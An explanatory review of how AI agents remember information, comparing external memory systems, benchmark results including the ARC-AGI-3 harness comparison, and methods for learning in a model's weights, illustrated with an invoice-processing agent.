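A store that never overwrites anything avoids the problem. Zep, a commercial memory service that Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues introduced in *Zep* (2025), keeps facts in a graph. According to Zep's *Context Graph overview*, each fact links two entities by a relationship, as in "Kendra loves Adidas shoes", and the graph also represents where facts came from and how they change over time. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) explains that Zep's underlying software, Graphiti, keeps two timelines, one for when a fact was true and one for when the system recorded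 it. In such a graph, Marlow's 30-day terms would apply to orders up to 31 August and the 14-day terms to orders from 1 September, and the record would also show that the agent learned of the change on 12 August. If the agent looked up the terms by order date, it would get both invoices right.

A timestamp alone is not enough. *Time and Space* (2026) points out that in earlier systems the timestamp belongs to the memory and does not give the period in which the fact is valid. *ElephantBroker* (2026) records such periods, but ends an old fact's validity when its replacement enters the store. That rule works for a change that takes effect at once, but for Marlow it would end the old terms on 12 August, almost three weeks too early.

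Correct dates also have to affect the search. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026), which presents a competing system, claims that Zep ignores time when it retrieves facts. If so, a search might return both sets of terms and leave the model to determine which set applies. Filtering strictly by date causes other errors, because people misremember when things happened. A manager who asks about "the change two months ago" might mean one from three months ago. *SodaMem* (2026) therefore uses a matching date only to raise a fact's rank.

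Some changes are harder to detect because nobody announces them. For example, Marlow might send an email saying only that a larger company has bought it. The agent should suspect that payment terms will change, even though the email doesn't mention them. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists several systems and tests for facts that go out of date, including STALE, which covers implicit conflicts.

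A memory store can also have the opposite problem and accept changes too easily. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that few graph memories specify who may change a stored relationship. This gap is serious in an accounts department, where a criminal impersonating a supplier can email new bank details. If the agent accepts them, it would send the money to the wrong account even with a perfect record of when the details changed.

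### Linked notes and plain files

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on the Zettelkasten, a system of linked index cards. Each note holds the original text, the time, and keywords, tags and a description that a language model writes. When a new note arrives, the software finds the most similar existing notes, and the model decides which to link to it. The model can also use the new note to revise the similar notes' descriptions, keywords and tags, replacing the old versions. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code makes two model calls for each new note, one to describe it and one to do both the linking and the revising.

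Marlow's August email could therefore lead the system to add "replaced from September" to the old note's description, which would help the agent later. But the same step could wrongly change the description of a note about another packaging supplier. Although that note's original text would remain, the search also uses descriptions, so a bad rewrite affects what the agent finds.

The simplest store is a folder of text files. The agent might keep one page per supplier and a short index that it reads at the start of each session. Many programming agents work this way, using a file such as CLAUDE.md for project instructions. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* treats these files as one way for an agent to manage its own memory. Their main advantage is that an employee can open the page on Marlow, see that it is wrong and fix it. But they depend on the agent to update the right page, avoid leaving contradictory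 lines and keep the index short enough to be useful.

Office software already stores much of what an office agent needs to remember. Accounting software, for example, has a field for each supplier's payment terms. An agent that updates this field correctly and checks it before every payment doesn't need its own note of the terms. Human employees rely on such records too. The agent needs its own memory only for information that has no field, such as who at a supplier actually answers questions.

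The large consumer products combine several of these methods. ChatGPT and Claude write short memories about a user and include them in later conversations, and Gemini can draw on earlier chats. Early versions of these features saved many irrelevant facts. They have improved, but some models still bring up a stored note where it does not belong.

### Training a model to use its memory

In most of these systems, a developer's rules or prompts determine how the agent uses its memory. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) covers 218 papers from 2023 to 2025 and finds that researchers increasingly use RL to train models to manage memory instead. Du gives the example of Agentic Memory, a 2026 system that trains a model to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard information. The model learned to summarise its history before its context window was full,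 although the training was expensive.

The difficulty is that a note's value may become apparent only much later. The invoice agent writes its note about Marlow in week six, but the note does not affect a payment until week ten. By then the agent has taken thousands of other actions, and it is hard to tell from a single reward at the end which of them helped. *Mem-T* (2026) tries to supply more frequent rewards. Its model can also store a start and an end time with each fact, as Marlow's terms require.

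Developers could also train note-taking directly. A model would finish a task and write notes, and a fresh copy would then attempt other tasks with those notes. The score would depend on how well both copies did, with a small penalty for long notes. Most of the later tasks would resemble the first, so that useful notes raise the score. A few would be unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. This is a sketch, but it uses reinforcement learning methods that companies already apply to other skills.

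### The case that notes are enough

Prosaic continual learning is the view that long contexts and good notes can replace learning in the weights for most practical purposes. It is "prosaic" because it requires no theoretical breakthrough. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that it will always see and longer documentation that it can look up. When the developer releases a better model, the new model inherits the notes, then corrects and shortens them.

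A rough calculation suggests that an agent need not run out of space for notes in its context window. If the task at hand takes up half of a million-token window, 500,000 tokens are left for notes. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each would fill that space in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day and puts the rest in documentation, the space lasts 500 days, and several new models will probably have appeared by then.

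Supporters say early systems did poorly because good notes are hard to write. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and predict how that copy will interpret a few sentences. Better models should be better at both, and RL can train models to write better notes. If this is right, scaling in the wide sense would improve an agent's memory even though the memory is stored outside the model.

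Notes also have practical advantages over learning in the weights. Han and colleagues find that external stores best support tracing a memory to its source, controlling access to it and deleting it, while changes to weights are the hardest to audit. An employer can remove a wrong payment term from a file in seconds and keep using the file after switching to a new model. An employer that trained a model's weights on its work would have to repeat the training for each new model.

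### The case that notes cannot carry skill

Critics reply that notes record what an agent found out, but don't make it more capable. A person can read an excellent manual on negotiation and still negotiate badly. After three months, a good accounts clerk knows which irregular invoices deserve a phone call, but might be unable to write down how to recognize them. Even if a rule can be put into words, the model has to read and apply it afresh each time, whereas a person learns through practice to apply it automatically.

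This argument is too strong if "notes" includes everything an agent can store. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves working routines as programs, with a description of each so that it can find them again. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, use the word "skill" for a reusable procedure that includes checks and ways to recover from errors. They argue that skills, together with a persistent workspace of files and tools, turn a chatbot into something more like a colleague. The invoice agent could write a program that matches invoices to orders and run it for years without working out the method again.

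Stored examples can capture some judgement that nobody has put into words. The agent could keep 500 irregular invoices with a record of what happened after each, and retrieve the ten most similar whenever a new one looks odd. A model that learns well from examples in its context window might then judge the new invoice almost as well as the clerk. This would work best where similar cases recur and their outcomes become known, and less well for a negotiation, where the outcome depends on many choices and the agent may never learn which one mattered.

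Supporters of prosaic continual learning concede that notes supply information and that real gains in intelligence come only with the next generation of models. Their position therefore depends on developers continuing to release better models and on jobs where the local knowledge is mostly facts, rules and procedures. Invoice processing appears to be such a job. To deal with Marlow's terms, the agent needed a correct record and the right date to look up, rather than a new ability.

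## Controlled tests of agent memory

Researchers test which memory designs help by giving each one to the same language model and comparing the scores. The weights stay the same, so a large difference must come from the software around the model.

Most of these tests measure recall. LoCoMo uses questions about long conversations, each spread over about 35 sessions. Some questions require a system to combine facts from different sessions, such as the names of a speaker's pets. LongMemEval uses longer histories and includes facts that change. For example, a user might say in March that she runs twice a week, say in May that she now runs three times, and ask in July how often she runs.

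Other tests measure whether a record of earlier work helps an agent act. In DB-Bench, part of the 2025 test LifelongAgentBench, an agent carries out operations on a database. It might have to correct some rows and then insert a new row that depends on the correction. The agent succeeds if the table ends up in the right state. Such tasks are closer to a clerk's job than answering questions about past events, which is rarely a job by itself.

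### Twelve memory systems compared

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, tested 12 memory systems on 11 datasets, including the three above. They added two simple baselines, one that put the history straight into the context window and one that ran an ordinary similarity search over it. Two of the researchers had helped create MemOS, one of the systems tested.

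No system was best on every benchmark. Zep, which stores dated facts in a graph, did best on LongMemEval, where a GPT-5.4 grader accepted 48.0% of its answers. MemOS, which combines several kinds of store, came first on LoCoMo with only 11.5% exact matches, but exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. On DB-Bench, MemoChat, which keeps structured memos in the context window, completed 55.4% of the tasks, while the full-history baseline had the most exact matches, at 48.2%.

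LongMemEval's questions about changed facts resemble the invoice agent's problem with Marlow's payment terms. The table below shows how often the answers contained the expected wording. Overall quality is the average of six measures from LoCoMo and LongMemEval, each rescaled so that the worst result is 0 and the best is 100. The time per question includes a share of the time needed to build the memory.

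| System | Right after a fact changed | Overall quality | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 44.4% | over 84 | 155.1 |
| Cognee | 37.8% | over 84 | 116.5 |
| MemoryOS | 35.6% | 82.0 | 28.6 |
| MemTree | 31.1% | 63.5 | 15.9 |
| A-MEM | 26.7% | 57.7 | 17.9 |
| LightMem | 15.6% | 48.3 | 3.7 |
| Mem0 | 15.6% | 21.4 | 35.9 |
| MemoChat | 8.9% | 28.0 | 15.4 |

Both baselines answered 20.0% of the questions about changed facts correctly. Zep more than doubled that score, while Mem0, which edits or deletes old facts as new ones arrive, did worse than using no memory system. This fits the argument for keeping old facts with their dates. But Zep still failed on more than half of the questions, and it was slow. If an agent handled 40 invoices a day and needed one lookup for each, the lookups would take Zep about an hour and three-quarters. That is acceptable for overnight processing but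 not during a phone call with a supplier.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the time a memory system takes mainly to how much of its store each new entry affects. LightMem adds entries to a log, and MemTree updates one branch of a tree. Systems that reorganise large parts of the store take much longer, especially with long inputs. On LongBench, a test of questions about long texts, LightMem took 17 seconds per question and A-MEM took 552.

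Finding one relevant note is easier than finding everything an answer requires. LoCoMo marks the passages that contain the evidence for each answer, so researchers can score the search separately from the answer. SimpleMem, which compresses what it stores, ranked the right evidence first most often, but only 39.0% of the time. A-MEM had the evidence among its top ten results 85.9% of the time, probably because its notes link to one another. Plain similarity search had particular trouble with old evidence. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 37.1 to 7.4 as the evidence moved further back in the conversation.

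The researchers also changed one part of a system at a time. LightMem scored 38.9 on LoCoMo when it stored the user's exact words, but 15.6 when a language model first summarised each session. Removing only filler words made almost no difference on LoCoMo, but on LongMemEval it lowered the share of correct answers from 26.0% to 10.7%. Making the tree in MemTree deeper helped very little, because better organisation cannot restore details that a summary has left out. These results support Du's advice to keep the raw records.

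Extra processing helped more during the search. When SimpleMem's model planned what to look for before searching, correct answers on LongMemEval rose from 17.0% to 21.7%. Having the model also reflect on the search brought no further gain.

### When simple methods are enough

*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many memory tests are now too small to test memory. A LoCoMo conversation has about 20,000 tokens, and the smaller version of LongMemEval has 103,000. A model with a million-token context window can read either in full. Only the larger version of LongMemEval, at more than a million tokens, forces a system to store information elsewhere.

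They recommend reporting a simple difference:

Δ = score with the memory system − score with the full history in the context window

Both scores must come from the same model. Jiang and colleagues base their warning on the size of the tests and do not measure Δ, but it can be calculated from the comparison of 12 systems. On LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, Δ is +24.4 percentage points for Zep and positive for six of the 11 systems with published scores. On LoCoMo's questions about time, the full history gives 8.1% exact matches. MemOS reaches 8.9%, and the other ten systems do worse than the full history. A plausible reason is that summaries and isolated facts lose the order of events, which a complete transcript preserves.

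The gain also depends on the underlying model, though the two studies seem to differ on how much. When Jiang and colleagues switched the memory system Nemori from GPT-4o-mini to the much smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.45. Memory software requires the model to write entries in a strict format, and the share of badly formatted output rose from 18% to 30%. SimpleMem, which requires less of the model, had far fewer formatting errors with either model, but its score also dropped, from 0.29 to 0.10. Failed writes can be hard to notice because the agent still talks fluently as its memory becomes less reliable.

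Zhou and colleagues tested six memory set-ups with four models, including GPT-5.4, and the ranking of the set-ups barely changed from model to model. MemOS scored between 32.2 and 41.2 on LoCoMo, depending on the model. It answered some questions about the latest state of affairs correctly with all four models, while plain similarity search got them wrong with all four. A model must be able enough to write usable notes, but beyond that point, a better model still cannot answer from a note that the search failed to find. A larger model alone may therefore not fix a bad memory system, unless the model also controls the search.

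Rankings also depend on who writes the grading instructions. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, three of whom helped to develop the memory system MAGMA, a language model graded six systems under three sets of instructions. MAGMA came first under its own developers' instructions, and Nemori came first under its developers' instructions. Under the instructions from SimpleMem's developers, MAGMA came first narrowly and SimpleMem came fifth. The overall order was fairly stable, but a small lead is little evidence that one system is better than another.

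Speed is a weak reason to add a memory system to short histories. With the full LoCoMo history in its context window, the model took 1.7 seconds to answer, compared with 1.2 seconds for A-MEM and 32 seconds for MemoryOS. Building A-MEM's store took 15 hours. A-MEM saves about half a second per question, so it would take nearly 100,000 questions to make up that time. Nemori built its index faster but used about 7 million tokens.

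### Full windows and the limits of search

Giving a model the full text works less well as the text gets longer. On short texts in LongBench, the full-text baseline answered 42.6% of the questions correctly and SimpleMem answered 35.2%. On medium-length texts, the baseline fell to 19.0%, while SimpleMem scored 34.9%. A text can therefore fit in the context window and still contain enough irrelevant material to reduce the model's accuracy.

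This drop is steeper in some models than in others, and it may be smaller in newer ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that a fuller window can "slightly impair" the performance of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, but gives no separate figure for that effect. If the effect is now small, one argument for external memory is weaker, though the window's length is still limited.

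When each note has only one vector, similarity search may be unable to return some pairs of notes as its top two results. For example, if every vector has two numbers and the same length, ten notes are ten points on a circle, and the query is another point on it. The two notes nearest to the query are always next to each other on the circle. Ten notes form 45 possible pairs but only ten pairs of neighbours, so no query can return any of the other 35 pairs.

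Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which allow many more combinations. Orion Weller and colleagues proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) that the number of dimensions still limits which combinations of documents a search can return. They also built a test with very simple questions that required many different combinations, and leading embedding models did badly on it.

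An accounts department might run into this limit with a question such as "Which suppliers have changed their terms and also disputed a payment?" The notes that answer it may have little else in common. But the proof applies only to a single search with one vector per note, so an agent can avoid the limit by searching separately for changed terms and disputes, then comparing the lists. Keyword search, which in effect gives every word its own dimension, can also avoid it. A larger language model doesn't remove the limit on a single search, but it may be better at planning several searches.

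### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 puts agents into unfamiliar games without instructions. Its organisers ran the same model with two ways of keeping its earlier work, which provides an unusually clear comparison even though the test was not designed to measure memory. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the benchmark, describes small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to click on a cell. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who forgets those rules has to discover them again.

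For each level, the score compares the number of actions that a typical successful person needed, h, with the number that the AI needed, a:

level score = (h/a)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. The formula limits the extra credit an AI can earn for using fewer actions than a person, and it gives later levels more weight. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

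GPT-5.6 Sol did better in July but still scored only 7.8%. OpenAI investigated and found that the official harness, the software connecting the model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its recent moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with summaries. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the set-up is public, so others can repeat the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its standard settings exist to keep comparisons between companies fair.

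ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on a set of 55 games that it does not publish, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward whatever notes it chose to write. Astra developed a compact shorthand for this, recording the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own methods of keeping private reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize ran each version at six levels of reasoning effort:

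| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different rows. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences within the right-hand column may be due to chance. Chance does not explain gaps of this size at every level.

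Because Astra's weights were the same throughout, a better model cannot explain the gap. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a very large improvement that reflects a better model.

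It is less clear which part of the Provider Adapter helped, because ARC Prize did not test retained reasoning and compaction separately. The bottom row of the table suggests that retained reasoning is not the whole explanation. If Astra does no private reasoning at that setting, it has none to retain, yet its score rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. The low score for "low" effort with the Standard harness is also odd. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately puts more of its thinking in its visible notes, which that harness keeps. These are guesses, and a test that switched on one feature at a time would provide better evidence.

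OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. The Standard harness therefore puts Astra in a situation it was not trained for, which may explain part of the gap. A model with more training in taking notes might do well with either harness.

The gap shows that much of the model's apparent weakness came from the software around it. It is not evidence of long-term memory, because ARC Prize designed the games to take people about 20 minutes at most, and nothing the Provider Adapter keeps from one game is needed in the next.

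Other companies' models have since caught up. As of November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not name the harness, but its score of 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, not the Standard one.

Software can also raise a score without making an agent more general. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The result would be impressive on unseen games but much less so on the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0% on another.

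Price is a separate obstacle to using such an agent at work. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

### From short tests to months of work

A whole LoCoMo conversation is about as long as a quarter of the invoice agent's working day, and a million tokens of LongMemEval equal two and a half of its working weeks. Even the larger version of LongMemEval therefore covers only a fraction of a job that lasts for months. Performance could well be worse over three months, since plain similarity search already had trouble with evidence from much earlier in a short conversation.

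The scores for changed facts are also far too low to let an agent make payments unsupervised. Part of the shortfall comes from strict marking and weaker models, and payment terms belong in the accounting system anyway. But if the accounting system has no field for a piece of information, these results give little reason to trust a standard memory product with it without checks.

ARC-AGI-3 gives more reason for optimism about work that an agent can finish in one session, because keeping a complete record seems to work very well on it. Keeping the full history also did well on DB-Bench. Over several months, though, the record no longer fits in the context window, so the agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. The recall tests show the largest losses when agents have to make this choice.

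None of these scores measures whether an agent does a job better in its third month than in its first. To find out, researchers could have the same model process several months of real invoices twice, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped every night. If the error rate kept falling only in the run with memory intact, that would be direct evidence that external memory can replace some of what an employee learns on the job.

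## Experiments that change the model itself: learning in the weights and new memory layers

An agent with excellent notes still runs on the same model it started with. Researchers who think notes cannot convey skill want the model's weights to change as the agent works. All training changes weights, but repeated training on small amounts of new material can damage a model in two ways. It can destroy old knowledge, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can gradually make the model worse at learning anything new, which is called plasticity loss.

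### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose a tiny network predicts how many days an employer has to pay a supplier. It has two weights, u and v. It uses u for every supplier and adds v only for Marlow Packaging. At first u is 30 and v is 0, so it correctly predicts 30 days for every supplier. Marlow then changes its terms to 14 days, and the network trains only on Marlow's new invoices. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so training lowers both by the same amount and stops at u = 22 and v = −8. The prediction for Marlow is now correct, but the prediction for every other supplier has dropped to 22 days, although their terms haven't changed.

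Mixing in invoices from other suppliers would prevent this, because the only values that fit all the invoices are u = 30 and v = −16. Allowing only v to change would give the same result without any old data, but someone would have to know that v is the weight specific to Marlow. In a model with billions of weights, nobody knows in advance which weights are specific to one supplier.

AI companies can mix old data with new, but Transformer describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as a more popular technique. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Google lets business customers adapt Gemini with LoRA, but the technique works only for small changes, not large new skills. Transformer also mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more than smaller ones, so scaling is not an obvious solution.

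### Plasticity loss and model size

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, June 2026) tested whether scale cures plasticity loss. The researchers trained eight Transformers, with 5 million to 314 million weights, on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. Each language got 5 billion tokens, and the cycle then repeated with new text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its prediction error fell, and discarded the copy.

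Practice with other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at it. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and the model with 83 million weights after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the point where decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10^−5 × P^0.8269

P is the number of weights, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training before the decline. Because the exponent is below 1, a model with ten times as many weights can train on only 6.7 times as many tokens before the decline. The formula predicts that the decline begins after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

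Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays plasticity loss but cannot prevent it. How much this matters depends on how much a model has to learn. The invoice agent reads about 20 million tokens in a working year, so 90,000 such agents would together read 1.8 trillion. On these figures, plasticity loss is a minor concern for one agent learning one job, but a more serious one for a shared model that learns from a workforce of agents.

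Ordinary pretraining may also reduce a model's plasticity. The three smallest models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages declined too, though the largest of the three took longer to fall below its initial performance (475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion). A model could therefore lose some of its ability to learn before it starts work.

The formula is uncertain for current models, which are far larger than any in the experiment. The effect was small enough that differences between the training languages often hid it. The effect fits an earlier study by Springer and colleagues, in which models with 1 billion weights became harder to adapt after training on more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent harm at 2 trillion.

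Nobody knows what causes the loss of plasticity. In one model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become almost inactive, but another model lost plasticity without any such increase in inactive units. If inactive units are part of the problem, resetting them might be an easy remedy, but the study did not try this.

### Changing only a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) describe an automatic way to find the equivalent of v, the weight specific to Marlow. They replaced part of one layer in a model with 1.3 billion weights with a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model looks up the slots that match it best, much as attention looks up earlier words, but the slots contain weights that training can change.

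When new text arrives, the software counts which slots it uses and gives each slot i a score:

score = (share of lookups that go to slot i) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that also use the slot. Suppose a slot handles basic grammar and gets 2% of the lookups. All 1,000 reference batches use it too, so its score is 0.02 × log(1) = 0. Another slot gets 0.5% of the lookups, but only nine reference batches use it, so it scores 0.023. Training changes only the slots with the highest scores.

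Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then gave it a separate test of general knowledge. Its score on that test fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with the sparse method, which changed 500 slots at each step. The model learned the new facts just as well with the sparse method. Gentler training of all the weights caused less forgetting, but the model also learned less.

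An 11% loss is still a problem if it accumulates. If each further thousand facts lowered the score by another 11%, less than a third of the original score would remain after ten thousand. The method also needs a model with memory slots, which standard models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models and reports rapid learning with minimal forgetting.

Both studies taught models facts, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an external store is the obvious alternative for these. They hope the method will eventually let coding agents improve with experience, where it is much less clear what a search should retrieve, but they have not tested it on such skills.

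### Models that write their own training data

A method that protects old knowledge may still fail to teach the model new knowledge. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, questions about short passages it could not see. Before training on a passage, it answered 32.7% correctly. Training directly on the passage raised this only to 33.5%. When the model also wrote down implications of the passage and trained on those too, it reached 39.7%. For Marlow's email, an implication might be that an order from 2 September falls under the new terms and one from 28 August does not.

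SEAL uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to write better training material. The model writes several versions, and SEAL trains a copy of the model on each, then rewards the version whose copy answers the most questions correctly. After two rounds, accuracy was 47.0%, slightly better than with material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Accuracy was 43.8% when the model was trained on 200 passages together.

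SEAL also did well on visual puzzles in which the model chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. A Llama model with a billion weights succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before RL. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

Using SEAL in an office would be difficult. Testing one version of the training material takes 30 to 45 seconds, and each passage needs a set of questions with known answers, which a supplier's email does not include. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions too. They found that accuracy on earlier passages declined as the model learned new ones, so better training material does not prevent forgetting.

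### Learning from an example in the context window

Showing a model an example often lets it do something it cannot do alone. In a test of choosing the right software command, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 42% of requests without help and on all of them when shown an expert's answer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to train the model. One copy of the model, the student, sees only the request and writes an answer. Another copy, the teacher, also sees the expert's answer and gives its own probabilities for each token the student wrote. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

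Ordinary training on examples makes a model imitate someone else's wording. Self-distillation trains on the model's own attempts, as RL does, but needs no reward. It also changes the model less, because the teacher is the same model with one more document in its context.

The researchers taught the model about natural disasters in 2025, which its pretraining data did not cover. With self-distillation, 89% of its answers were correct in every detail, compared with 80% after ordinary training on questions and answers. The difference was larger for indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, where the scores were 98% and 80%. In another experiment, a model trained with self-distillation learned three skills one after another and kept all of them, while ordinary training damaged each skill as soon as training on the next one began.

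But on the facts, the original model did slightly better, at 91% and 100%, when software placed the right article in its context window. This experiment therefore does not show that learning in the weights stores facts better than a good external memory, though it could have an advantage in practice, where searches often fail to find the right document.

Self-distillation worked better in larger models. A model with 3 billion weights learned less from it than from ordinary training, but self-distillation beat ordinary training by four percentage points with 7 billion weights and by seven with 14 billion. This is probably because larger models make better use of the example and so are better teachers. If the trend continues, scaling would make learning in the weights easier, which would partly offset the bad news about plasticity. The evidence for the trend covers only three model sizes and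 one subject, chemistry.

The method uses about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary training, depends on good demonstrations, and still causes some forgetting. Some student models also picked up the teacher's habit of beginning answers with "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text.

### Layers that learn while reading

The methods so far need a separate training run. Titans, a design from Google Research, changes some of its weights each time it processes text. As Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, explain, attention handles a short stretch of recent text, and a small additional network serves as long-term memory. For each token, the model computes a key and a value, and the memory network tries to predict the value from the key. Its error determines how its weights change:

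S(t) = η S(t−1) − θ ∇ℓ

M(t) = M(t−1) + S(t)

M is the memory network's weights, ℓ is its prediction error, and ∇ℓ is the direction of weight change that would increase that error most. Behrouz and colleagues use the size of ∇ℓ as a measure of surprise, so an email with new payment terms changes the memory much more than a routine invoice does. θ sets the strength of this effect, and η sets how much of the surprise carries forward, so that the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. A further step lets old contents fade.

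The largest Titans model, with 760 million weights, averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense, against 48.6% for a Transformer of the same size. The best version found an item hidden in 16,000 tokens of text at least 95% of the time, while three rival designs without full attention dropped to zero in the hardest variant of the task. *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made its results hard to reproduce.

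A later design from the same group, Hope, has layers that change at different speeds. *Nested Learning* (2025) presents it as a middle ground between attention, which adapts immediately but stores nothing permanently, and ordinary weights, which retain what they have learned but stay fixed during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model lost most of the first language when it learned the second, while a version with three speeds of memory kept nearly all of it. The largest Hope model built from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, and the group also added the multi-speed layers to a Llama model with 8 billion.

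*Nested Learning* describes forgetting as a natural result of compressing information into a network of limited size, and does not claim to eliminate it. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the design was not a breakthrough and probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". According to Transformer, the tests also did not examine whether Hope could learn new skills in real settings.

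A standard architecture can also learn while it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses a Transformer whose attention covers only a sliding window of recent text. The model continues next-token training on the text it reads, so the text has already influenced the weights by the time it leaves the window. An earlier training phase sets the starting weights so that this works well. A model with 3 billion weights gained as much from longer texts as a Transformer with full attention did, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens.

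That is only about a day and a half of the invoice agent's work. Hope has handled much longer texts, with reported accuracy above 90% at 10 million tokens, or about six months of invoices. But the test was a puzzle with facts scattered through long documents, and the researchers had trained the model for it. Remembering facts across that much text is a start, but it does not establish that a model can improve at a job over six months.

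### Why products still have fixed weights

According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), no frontier model can learn by updating its weights during use, which means that none uses any of the methods above. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, has mentioned Titans as a possible addition to future Gemini models. Outsiders cannot be certain about the newest models because the leading companies do not publish their full designs.

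One obstacle is the cost of running a different model for each user. A server can efficiently answer many users together when they share the same weights. If each user's copy has learned something different, the server loses much of that efficiency and has to store every copy. A personal copy of a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and frontier models are much larger. Titans reduces the problem by changing only its memory network, while Hope can change nearly all its weights.

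The obstacle is smaller for office work than for consumer chatbots. An insurance company could pay for one copy of the model, train it overnight on the company's files and let the whole staff use it. Even an expensive copy might be worth buying if it replaced part of a large payroll.

Safety is a harder problem. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that tests from before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Users could also teach it harmful behaviour, deliberately or not. A company would have to retest the model after each update, which favours occasional updates over constant ones.

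### Combining weights with external stores

*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, a March 2026 position paper by Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, also recommends occasional weight updates. It proposes a core model with a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory outside the weights. The agent records new experiences in long-term memory and can use them immediately. From time to time, when idle, it replays these experiences and trains the core model on them, much as the brain is thought to do during sleep.

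External records are easy to correct, but the store keeps growing and raw records do not generalise well to new cases. Weights are compact and generalise better, but items stored in them interfere with each other. So in the accounts department, Marlow's terms would stay in a record, while the weights could store the patterns common to thousands of irregular invoices.

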